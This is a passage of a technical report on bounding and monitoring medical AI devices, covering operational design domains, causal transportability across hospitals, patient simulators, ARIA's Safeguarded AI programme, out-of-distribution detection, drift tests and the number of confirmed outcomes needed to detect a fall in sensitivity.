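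The bound assumes that the rate *e* applies to the people the clinic admits. If *e* is an average over everyone the label covers, it may not apply to them, because a check that favours patients with complete records could change the mix of patients. People with long records tend to be sicker, so the rate among those admitted might exceed *e* even if *q* were zero.

### Boundaries from experts and from data

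The predicate's fields and limits must still be defined. Engineers of automated vehicles face the same task when they specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work. A self-driving car's domain might cover dry motorways in daylight.

Traditionally, experts write these domains by hand. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, describes one for a program that inspects photographs of welds. The experts limited image brightness, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and let the piece shift by up to 5 millimetres in the picture. A camera maker could set similar limits for retinal photographs.

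Khlaaf extends the idea to AI more broadly, including general-purpose models. The fields in her framework include the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could cause or spread harm, and personal characteristics such as age, pregnancy and health status. She calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. She leaves the probabilities to further research.

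Experts can exclude a group for a reason that appears in no dataset, such as a known danger in pregnancy, but they are less good at excluding combinations of values. Suppose a label allows ages from 22 to 90 and up to 60 years of diabetes. Taken separately, those ranges include a 25-year-old who has had diabetes for 50 years. No such patient can exist, but a system that mixed up two records might have to assess one.

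Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The method combines the scores with the formula

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

and counts a condition as inside if the total reaches a threshold. For example, a condition that scores 0.6 from each of two records has a total of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The developers choose in advance what share of genuine cases they are willing to exclude by mistake, and set the threshold from records they have held back.

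The method was tested on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains were known, using about 622,000 recorded states for the first and 386,000 for the second. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method classified as inside a domain were inside it. But at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the first domain and 46% of those inside the second, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

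In medicine, those missing parts would often be people. A boundary derived from the IDx-DR trial might leave out many Asian patients, because only 12 took part. That boundary would accurately reflect the evidence, but it would deny screening to people for whom the software probably works. The method can also include people it should exclude. If the records have no field for pregnancy, the method can't distinguish a pregnant woman from any other patient of her age.

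Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, and they present it as a supplement to expert judgement. For a clinical device, experts could first decide which patients to exclude, and the data could then show which of the remaining patients nobody has studied.

### Diagrams of what differs between hospitals

Neither kind of domain shows whether a result from one hospital applies at another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a mathematical theory of that question. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalisation and rarely state the assumptions that would permit it, which they call "licenses to transport". A label could be read as an informal licence of this kind.

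The theory starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In retinal screening, diabetes damages the retina, the retina and the camera determine the photograph, and the photograph determines the software's answer. The researcher then turns this into a selection diagram by adding a square with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two sites. As *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) explains, a variable with no arrow from a square has the same mechanism at both sites.

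The label for IDx-DR removes some of these arrows. It fixes the camera model, so a clinic that follows the label needs no square for "different camera" in its diagram. The label does not fix how advanced the disease is among a clinic's patients, so that variable still needs a square pointing to it. The manufacturer must then measure the variable at the new clinic or assume limits on it.

Once the diagram is complete, a set of algebraic rules called the do-calculus determines whether the effect of a treatment in one population can be calculated for another, and from which data. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in a characteristic *z*, such as age:

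*P**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P**(*z*)

The asterisk marks the new population, and "do(*x*)" means that someone assigns the treatment *x*, as in a trial, instead of observing who got it. The formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of the new population. Suppose a treatment prevents deterioration in 8 of 100 younger patients and 4 of 100 older ones. At a hospital where 80% of patients are older, it would prevent deterioration in 4.8 of every 100 patients.

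This resembles the reweighting of test results described earlier, but the diagram also shows when reweighting would be a mistake. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes two populations that have the same age distribution but differ in how another variable depends on age. Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals are older, so the treatment prevents 6 deteriorations per 100 at both. At the trial hospital, 90% of younger patients and 10% of older ones have an online account. At the second hospital, 90% of each group have one.

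In the trial, the treatment seems to work better in people with accounts (7.6 per 100) than in those without (4.4), because most account holders are young. An analyst who reweighted by accounts would predict 7.3 per 100 at the second hospital, but the correct answer is still 6. To find the error, the analyst would need a diagram that shows why account ownership differs, as well as the numbers.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional sepsis example with the same lesson. A model fails at a second hospital, and reweighting does not help because the hospitals use different monitors. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. A diagram whose square pointed at "measured value" instead of "patient" would have suggested calibration from the start.

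According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard version of the theory requires that both sites have the same variables and the same diagram, and that researchers know which mechanisms differ. Butler and colleagues note that several things usually change at once in healthcare. If a cautious researcher draws a square for every variable to mark a possible difference, no results can be transported. Leaving out an arrow from a square to a variable assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same at both hospitals, and researchers cannot check that assumption mathematically.

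These methods answer different parts of the question, so a world model could use all of them.

| Method | What it adds to the world model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain written by experts | Readable limits, including exclusions for known dangers | Misses combinations nobody thought of |
| Domain derived from data | The combinations that records actually contain | Leaves out valid but unrecorded conditions; includes recorded but unsafe ones |
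| Selection diagram | Which results carry over, and what to measure at a new site | Relies on unproved claims about what stays the same |
| Set of distributions | A promise that covers every patient mix in the set | A wide set gives a weak promise |

### Two working precedents

Regulators already accept evidence from some mathematical models of patients. The best-known example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. In 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in the early testing of algorithms that control insulin pumps.

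The simulator uses equations for how the body absorbs food, produces glucose and responds to insulin. It applies them to 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient has different parameters, so developers can see how an algorithm performs in people who respond strongly or weakly to insulin. They can also test dangerous situations, such as an overestimated meal, without risk to anyone.

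This simulator is a world model with a boundary. Its virtual patients all have type 1 diabetes, so a good result provides no evidence about type 2. The standard version also leaves out pregnancy, acute illness and the effects of exercise, all of which can change how much insulin a person needs. Good results in the simulator can justify moving on to a human trial, but the trial is still necessary.

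Running a simulator also provides weaker evidence than a proof. If an algorithm causes no severe low blood sugar in any of the 300 virtual patients, the true rate in patients like them could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes the 300 are a random sample of real patients. A verifier for guaranteed safe AI would have to cover every combination of parameters the model allows, not just 300.

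The second precedent is V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging whether a computer model used with medical devices is credible. It begins with the "context of use", a statement of the model's role and scope in answering a particular question. The amount of evidence required then depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

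Under this approach, a model is credible only for a particular use. The diabetes simulator might be good enough to decide whether an algorithm is ready for a small supervised trial, but not whether patients can use the algorithm unsupervised at home. A world model therefore has its own intended use. If a label covers adults and adolescents but experts have validated the world model only for adults, the certificate should cover only adults.

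V&V 40 helps people decide how much to trust a model, but it does not produce a probability that the model is wrong, so a verifier would need to get that probability from another source. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of such models also excludes standalone machine-learning models.

### ARIA's programme

The largest public effort to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under its first director, Dalrymple, and set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in real settings. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine research teams would work on applications.

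Some of the funded work concerned health, but none of the health projects ARIA describes is a diagnostic device. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a project by the company Lindus Health and an Oxford research group for designing clinical trials. Another models the supply chain for medicines.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in funding a team to develop specialised AI for the task, since general models would probably acquire the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models.

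ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and put cybersecurity first. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, current director Ammann lists medical-device controllers and healthcare triage only as possible applications. The programme's tools could still help, since they are meant to include a common language for models that combine physical processes, software, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A specification in that language could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is close to how a regulator weighs a screening test.

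The programme is due to end in late 2027. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a computer program, unlike a patient, has an exact definition. But proving that a firewall is secure would be little evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model of a diabetes clinic.

### Can anyone model patients and clinics well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI can object that the human body and clinical practice are too complicated to model soundly. A sound model must include everything that could happen, and nobody can list every interaction between diseases, drugs and genes. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

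*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds that formal verification scales poorly to large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. No formula defines "a photograph of an eye with retinopathy", so a verifier cannot prove that software recognises every such photograph. The report also warns that each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data.

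Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In a simple case, suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality, over *n* steps, with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This works much better for some devices than for others. A screening test makes one decision, so with an ε of 0.1% the guarantee survives with a probability of at least 99.9%. An insulin controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and the figure falls to 75% after one day. To keep it at 99% for a day, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in 29,000. (These are worst cases, because an error in the model need not harm anyone.)

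One proposal for human behaviour is that the model list the things people might do, without predicting which they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. This avoids the need for an accurate theory of how doctors and patients behave, but it can also make the guarantee too weak to be useful. If the model allows every patient with a positive result to ignore it, no screening program can be guaranteed to get a single case to a specialist. If the model assumes that at least half of these patients will attend a specialist appointment, a program with 85% sensitivity can be guaranteed to get about 42% of cases to one. The attendance figure has to come from observing real clinics.

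They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. That argument concerns very capable systems that might escape human control. It does not apply to software that grades retinal photographs, which can harm patients without an accurate model of the world.

The most persuasive defence of formal world models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. A clinic that trusts a sensitivity of 87% is already assuming that its patients resemble those in the trial. Writing the assumption down makes it no less likely to be true and lets other people challenge it. The danger is that a certificate may look more certain than the assumptions it depends on, especially to hospital staff who see the word "proved" but not the list of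 conditions.

The model for a screening program can also be much simpler than the objection implies. It needs the prevalence, the mix of severity, the error rate for each level of severity and the share of patients who attend a referral, each with a margin of error, but not a description of how diabetes damages the eye. The guarantee would be partly statistical. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%, so a conservative certificate would use that figure instead of the point estimate of 87%.

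An insulin controller also needs a model of physiology, but only of glucose and insulin, and researchers have built a useful one in the diabetes simulator. A general medical assistant is a much harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as an example of a specification that is difficult to write, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person receiving it.

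## How can a running system tell that it has left the boundary?

A clinic can leave the boundary by using the software on a single patient outside it, or because its patient population gradually changes. A membership check tests whether a given patient and input fall inside the boundary. A drift monitor tests whether the stream of patients, or the system's performance on it, has changed. A clinic needs both, because the mix of patients can change so that the stated sensitivity no longer holds, even if every patient passes the membership check. Most of these tests have to work without confirmed diagnoses, because the clinic does not yet know which patients have the disease.

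### Checking the record

The simplest membership check applies the label's formula to the patient's record before the software gives a result. Staff can confirm the type of clinic once, at installation. The software can confirm the camera model for every photograph, because image files usually record it. Age and earlier diagnoses come from the record, but the patient has to be asked about symptoms and pregnancy on the day.

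The system has to repeat the check at every visit. If a patient's first test leads to a diagnosis of retinopathy, the American label for IDx-DR no longer covers them when they return a year later.

A photograph of the retina will not reveal that a patient is pregnant, so the system can exclude her only by checking her record or asking. It also has to check the input, because the photograph may be blurred or belong to someone else even when the patient's record meets every condition.

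### Recognising an unfamiliar image

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that come from a different source or population than the training data. A detector scores each input and flags those above a threshold. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The easiest version of the task is almost solved. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, describes two programs that separate ordinary retinal photographs from other images, such as chest X-rays and brain scans, each with an AUC of 1.000. The simpler one uses 39 measurements, such as how round the picture is and whether its corners are dark, and takes 31 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

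That program was 99.9% accurate on 15,234 images from outside the development set, or about 15 errors. Only 597 of those images were retinal photographs, so if all the errors were on these, the program would wrongly reject 2.5% of them. Even a perfect version would accept a retinal photograph from a 12-year-old or an untested camera.

Harder cases need a comparison with the training data. One family of detectors uses the model's own confidence and flags an image if the probability of the model's preferred answer is low. Another uses the model's features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before it gives an answer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, shown here in its squared form:

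*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

Here *z* is the new image's features, μ_c is their average for class *c* in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary, individually and with one another. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the nearest class average, squared. If healthy eyes average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and no other class is closer, an image with a value of 16 is 3 standard deviations away, so *d* is 9.

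In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical image datasets. They trained three models, one each on tumour cells, surgical instruments and brain scans. The table gives results for "near" cases, which resemble the training images but differ in an important way, such as showing a different cancer or set of instruments. The last column shows how many of these the detector would accept at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

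| Detector | What it uses | AUC, tumour cells | AUC, surgery | AUC, brain scans | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Features from many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12% |
| ViM | Features and outputs | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 49% |
| MDS | Features from one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Maximum probability | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 92% |

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the top result may be misleading. MDSEns is very good at detecting a different scanner or stain, and most of the unfamiliar datasets differed in one of these ways. It did much worse on tumour images that came from the same scanner and institution as the training data but showed a different type of cell. Its setup also uses examples of unfamiliar images, but a manufacturer may not know in advance what a clinic will send.

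The surgical model's confidence did little better than guessing at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. When the model labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on unfamiliar images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs.

A detector like ViM could still reduce harm. In the earlier screening example, 5% of the admitted patients were outside the label, and the bound on the overall rate of harm was 0.345%. If the clinic also ran a detector that accepted 95% of the patients inside the label and 49% of those outside it, the share of admitted patients outside the label would fall to about 2.6% and the bound to about 0.23%. The clinic would also turn away 5% of the patients inside the label. This assumes that photographs of patients outside the label look different from those of patients inside it, which is unlikely if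 they are outside it because of pregnancy or an earlier diagnosis.

### Unusual inputs and unreliable outputs

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not reliably identify wrong answers. The software may correctly grade a photograph from an untested camera, and it may misgrade a familiar one, for example because the damage is on the border between mild and moderate, where even experts disagree.

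In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most detectors test for unusual features or an uncertain output, which is different from testing whether the input is unfamiliar. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only features that help with that task. If an aeroplane has some of the features the network associates with dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog.

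In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUC was only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A retinopathy program could have the same weakness. If its training did not require it to learn the signs of a rare eye tumour, the features it extracts from an eye with that tumour might resemble those of a healthy eye.

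For larger networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, which suggests the features lacked the necessary information. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful features differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another, so choosing them would require knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar images the system would receive.

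Confidence is still useful in a clinic, where the aim is to avoid wrong answers rather than to identify where an image came from. Low confidence is a good reason to abstain on a familiar but ambiguous case. But abstaining when confidence is low does not prevent confident errors on unfamiliar patients, which are the errors a membership check most needs to prevent.

### Similarity to the test data

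A performance claim is based on the test data, so it makes sense to compare a patient with the people in the test. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a voluntary tool for this called Digital Similarity Analysis. It would compare the patient's image with the device's training and test images and alert the doctor to an outlier before they use the device.

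The score would combine four quantities:

- the image's similarity to the training data as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- its similarity to the test data as a whole
- its similarity to the closest single test image.

The test data would matter more, because the manufacturer used them to check the device's performance. Clinics would send images to the manufacturer or a contractor for comparison, so the training data could stay confidential.

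The proposal improves on a demographic summary of the training data because it would also pick up differences caused by equipment or the technician. But it has no test results yet. Paragon Health Institute acknowledges that an outlier is not a prediction of failure and that the thresholds would have to come from experiments.

The score would also be more informative if it included how the device performed on similar test images. If the device was right on 45 of the 50 test images closest to the patient's, the doctor could estimate its accuracy on such images at 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Resemblance to a single test image is much weaker evidence, especially if the device got that image wrong.

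### Checking what the model has found

A system can also check whether the model has found what it needs in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) develops such a check for a network that locates the corners of a runway in a photograph so that a landing system can work out the aircraft's position.

The researchers broke the network's features down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, and as "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. Content patterns included runway edges and markings, while style patterns included the textures of a particular simulator. By their measure, content patterns accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance.

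They then built a monitor that checks whether enough of the useful patterns are present. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it distinguished images with a runway from images without one (AUC 0.96). Valentin and colleagues call an image that fails this check "out of model scope". A photograph taken in permitted weather could lead to a confident answer and still fail the check because the network had not found a runway.

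A retinal program could similarly confirm that it had found the optic disc and the main blood vessels before reporting a negative result. This would catch some unusable photographs but not a missed haemorrhage, because a healthy eye and an eye with a haemorrhage the network cannot recognise could produce the same patterns. The aviation test also used artificial crops with all four runway corners outside the picture. Detecting these is closer to telling a retina from a chest X-ray than to noticing an unusual retina.

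### Changed data and worse performance

Checking patients one at a time cannot detect a change in the mix of patients, such as the larger share of atypical cases that lowered sensitivity below the promised level in the earlier example.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate statistical tests for changed data and worse performance. Each test assumes there is no problem and raises an alarm if the data would be too unlikely under that assumption. They cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools.

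| Test | Starting assumption | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Patients and images have the same distribution as before | No |
| Fall in performance | Performance has fallen by no more than an agreed margin | Yes |
| Minimum performance | Performance is at or above a required level | Yes |
| Changed pattern of errors | Patient characteristics and errors have the same joint distribution as before | Yes |

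A test for changed inputs can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Suppose the average age of a clinic's patients rises from 55 to 56, with a standard deviation of 12 years. With 10,000 patients in each period, the difference is nearly six standard errors, so almost any test would flag it. With 100 patients in each period, it is about 0.6 standard errors, and a test would probably miss it. The alarm depends heavily on the number of patients and does not show whether the extra year matters.

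*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) suggests monitoring how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. If a model ignores patients' postcodes, for instance, a change in postcodes does not affect those contributions. This avoids some irrelevant alarms, but a change in the contributions does not show that the predictions have become less accurate.

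Performance tests avoid this problem but can miss a decline in a small group. Suppose one group supplies 10% of the cases and its sensitivity falls from 87% to 57%, while everyone else's stays at 87%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 84%. A test of overall sensitivity would need about 825 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A test of the group alone would need only about a dozen confirmed cases from the group, which would accumulate after roughly 120 cases overall, but the hospital would have to know which group to test.

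The hospital can run the test for a changed pattern of errors without choosing a group in advance. Dolin and colleagues point out that the test can raise an alarm even if average performance is stable. It still needs outcomes, and its power can be low if it covers many patient characteristics at once.

### Certifying a model for a new hospital

A hospital without outcome data would ideally get either a guarantee of low error or a clear refusal. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a mathematical version of this. An algorithm receives labelled examples (inputs with the right answers) from an old hospital and unlabelled inputs from a new one. It either rejects the new hospital or accepts it and outputs a model.

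The algorithm must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the model's error rate at the new hospital is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the new hospital's inputs have the same distribution as the old hospital's, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by rejecting every hospital. Without soundness, it could accept them all.

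In the simplest version, the guarantee assumes that one rule from a known family gives the right answer for every patient at both hospitals. The general version allows for imperfect rules and measures how well the best single rule fits both places:

λ = min over *f* of [err_old(*f*) + err_new(*f*)]

The new error is then at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. If the best shared rule is wrong for 2% of patients at the old hospital and 3% at the new one, λ is 5%. If a new blood analyser changes what the measurements mean and the best shared rule is wrong for 20% of the new patients, λ is at least 20% and the guarantee is nearly useless. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. The hospital cannot calculate λ without outcomes from its own patients, so it must assume that λ is small.

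Many of the algorithms work by comparing averages. Suppose two risk scores are straight-line formulas for blood pressure *x*, and the difference between them is *a* + *bx*. The average squared difference is

*a*² + 2*ab* × E[*x*] + *b*² × E[*x*²]

where E means the average over patients. If the averages of *x* and *x*² are the same at both hospitals, so is the average squared difference between the scores. A model that is close to the correct rule at the old hospital must therefore be equally close at the new one. More complicated models require averages of higher powers and of products of several inputs. The algorithm rejects the new hospital if any of these averages differs too much.

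This takes far less data than confirming that the two distributions match in every respect, and it is efficient for some simple models, such as decision trees and weighted scores with a cut-off. But the results assume that the training inputs follow a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. Certification also takes much longer than ordinary learning for some other families of rules, such as the family of all rules in which adding a risk factor can never turn a positive result negative. That is a natural requirement for many medical risk scores.

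Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the method to neural networks that predict a number, such as a blood glucose level. If the algorithm accepts, the error at the new hospital satisfies

error_new ≤ opt + λ + ε

Here error means root-mean-square error, and opt is the lowest error that any network in the family can achieve at the old hospital. The result requires that extreme values be rare in the training inputs and that the outcomes at both hospitals not be too extreme, but it makes no assumption about the new hospital's inputs.

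For networks with one hidden layer and a standard smooth activation function, the algorithm's running time grows at a manageable rate when the training inputs are bounded. For a broader class of deep networks, the proven upper bound on running time is exponential, and its exponent doubles with each added layer. With three layers, 100 units in the first layer and an ε of 0.1, the bound is around 2^40,000 steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The true time could be shorter, but this result is not enough to certify a modern image network.

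The method also certifies a model that the algorithm itself trains. A hospital usually buys a finished device, and a regulator has authorised that version. To use the method as defined, the manufacturer would have to build its device with one of these algorithms.

### Rejecting patients instead of hospitals

PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, rejects individual patients instead of whole hospitals. The algorithm produces a model that may abstain. As Ginsberg and colleagues explain, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

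rejection rate on old patients + error rate on new patients ≤ ε

The error rate counts only wrong answers on patients the model accepts. With an ε of 5%, a model that rejects 2% of patients like the old ones could be wrong on at most 3% of the new ones. The guarantee does not limit how many new patients the model rejects, so at a very different hospital it could reject nearly all of them.

Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner can be turned into an algorithm for testable learning. Intuitively, if the model abstains on too many new patients, the algorithm can reject the whole hospital. PQ learning is more useful to a clinic with a few unusual patients, because the clinic can keep using the software for everyone else. However, PQ learning is harder to compute, even for some simple families of rules.

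The original PQ algorithm was impractical because it handled only yes-or-no answers, had no protection against overfitting, and needed a training set whose size grew with the square of the original set's size. For an original set of 10,000 examples, it would need on the order of 100 million.

### Finding shifts that could do harm

Ginsberg and colleagues developed a test for harmful covariate shift, a change in inputs that may make a model less accurate. They train new classifiers to agree with the existing model on data from the original hospital but to disagree with it as often as possible on new, unlabelled cases. The test raises an alarm if the classifiers can disagree much more often on the new cases than on fresh cases from the original hospital.

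For example, the rules "flag dark spots" and "flag dark spots or pale patches" might give the same answers for every patient in the training data, because none had pale patches without dark spots. If a new hospital has many patients with only pale patches, the two rules will disagree on those patients. The training data do not show which rule is right, so the hospital has no good reason to trust either.

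Agreement on the old data has to take priority, so with ten new cases the method gives each disagreement a weight of 1/11. Disagreeing on all ten then counts for less than agreeing on one more old case.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called D3M. It draws many slightly different versions of the model's final layer, measures the greatest disagreement between any of them and the original, and compares this with the disagreement on familiar data. The hospital does not need the training data, which may be confidential, and does not have to train anything.

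The table compares D3M with the earlier test, Detectron, and several others on data where performance was known to have fallen. It shows how often each test raised an alarm after 10, 20 or 50 new cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Test | Heart disease: 10 | 20 | 50 | Lymph node images: 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
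| Comparison of the model's outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 38% | 87% |

Both disagreement tests worked well on the lymph node images, even with ten cases. On the heart disease data, which came from different hospitals, they missed many of the declines. D3M was also erratic there, with an average detection rate of 25% at 20 cases and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, performance fell and D3M detected the change. A hospital would want a monitor to behave this way, but D3M's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift in the data.

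| Method | What it can reject | What a hospital learns if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Testable learning | The new hospital as a whole | Error is low, if one rule fits both hospitals |
| PQ learning | Individual patients | Few accepted patients get a wrong answer, if one rule fits both hospitals |
| Disagreement tests | Nothing; they raise an alarm | The test found no evidence of a harmful shift |

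Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their framework. These models' performance can change when people word their requests differently. A monitor for a medical chatbot would also have to distinguish an unusual description of a common problem from a problem the label does not cover.

### Why inputs cannot reveal a concept shift

A test that uses only inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to disease. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients at a hospital have a raised blood marker, and 160 of them have the disease the software is meant to detect. A new illness then replaces most of those cases and raises the marker in the same way. The hospital still sees 200 patients with a raised marker, but only 40 of them have the original disease.

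The software flags the same 200 patients in both periods, but its positive predictive value falls from 80% to 20%. If the inputs have the same distribution in both periods, any test based on them must raise an alarm equally often in each, so a better algorithm or more patients would not help detect the fall. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without outcomes.

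Adding the software's outputs does not solve the problem, because the software computes them from the inputs. Suppose the software has 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the prevalence is 24%. It flags 28.5% of patients. If that share rises to 36.2%, the prevalence may have risen to 34%, but the same rise would occur if the prevalence stayed at 24% and specificity fell to about 80%. The hospital might need more specialist appointments in the first case and new software in the second.

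A concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs. COVID-19 changed what a fever meant and also brought in more patients with fevers, so an input monitor could have given an early warning. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Dolin and colleagues note that the usual test for covariate shift assumes the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and a hospital usually cannot verify this without outcome data.

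### How many outcomes does it take?

Outcome data can reveal a fall in performance whatever the cause, but they are expensive. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a program's sensitivity is still at least 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 77%. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cases of disease is

*n* = [*z*_α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

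Here *p*₀ is 0.87 and *p*₁ is 0.77. The multipliers *z*_α and *z*_β are 1.645 for the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 for the 80% chance of detection. This gives

*n* = (0.553 + 0.354)² / 0.01 ≈ 83

The hospital doesn't know in advance who has the disease, so it has to examine enough patients to find 83 cases.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients to examine at 24% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
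|---|---|---|---|
| 87% to 67% | 23 | About 100 | 1,150 |
| 87% to 77% | 83 | About 350 | 4,150 |
| 87% to 82% | 308 | About 1,280 | 15,400 |

A clinic that fully examines 20 patients a week would need about four months to detect the ten-point fall in sensitivity at 24% prevalence, and four years at 2%. Fifty such clinics could together collect enough data at 2% prevalence in about a month. But the pooled data would show only whether average sensitivity had fallen, and one failing clinic would barely change the average.

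The full examination has to include people with negative results, because the missed cases are among them. Many clinics follow up only positive results, which makes a fall in sensitivity hard to detect. At 24% prevalence and 90% specificity, a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 77% lowers the share of positive results that are correct only from 73% to 71%.

A clinic could examine a random tenth of its patients to save money, but it would screen about 3,500 people before it had enough data. At 77% sensitivity, the software would miss about 190 cases among them, compared with about 110 at 87%. Dolin and colleagues suggest examining the most informative patients, such as those with the least certain predictions. That could reduce the number of examinations, but the analysis has to correct for how patients were selected, and this selection may miss errors in high-confidence predictions.

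### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes take years to appear. Sybil, an AI program that reads chest scans, predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer up to six years ahead. A hospital that began using it in 2026 could not fully check its first six-year predictions until 2032. By then, the hospital might have new scanners and a different version of the software.

Hospitals can use a substitute measure that is available sooner. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for a 90-day outcome. They warn that these substitutes can be inaccurate and become less reliable over time.

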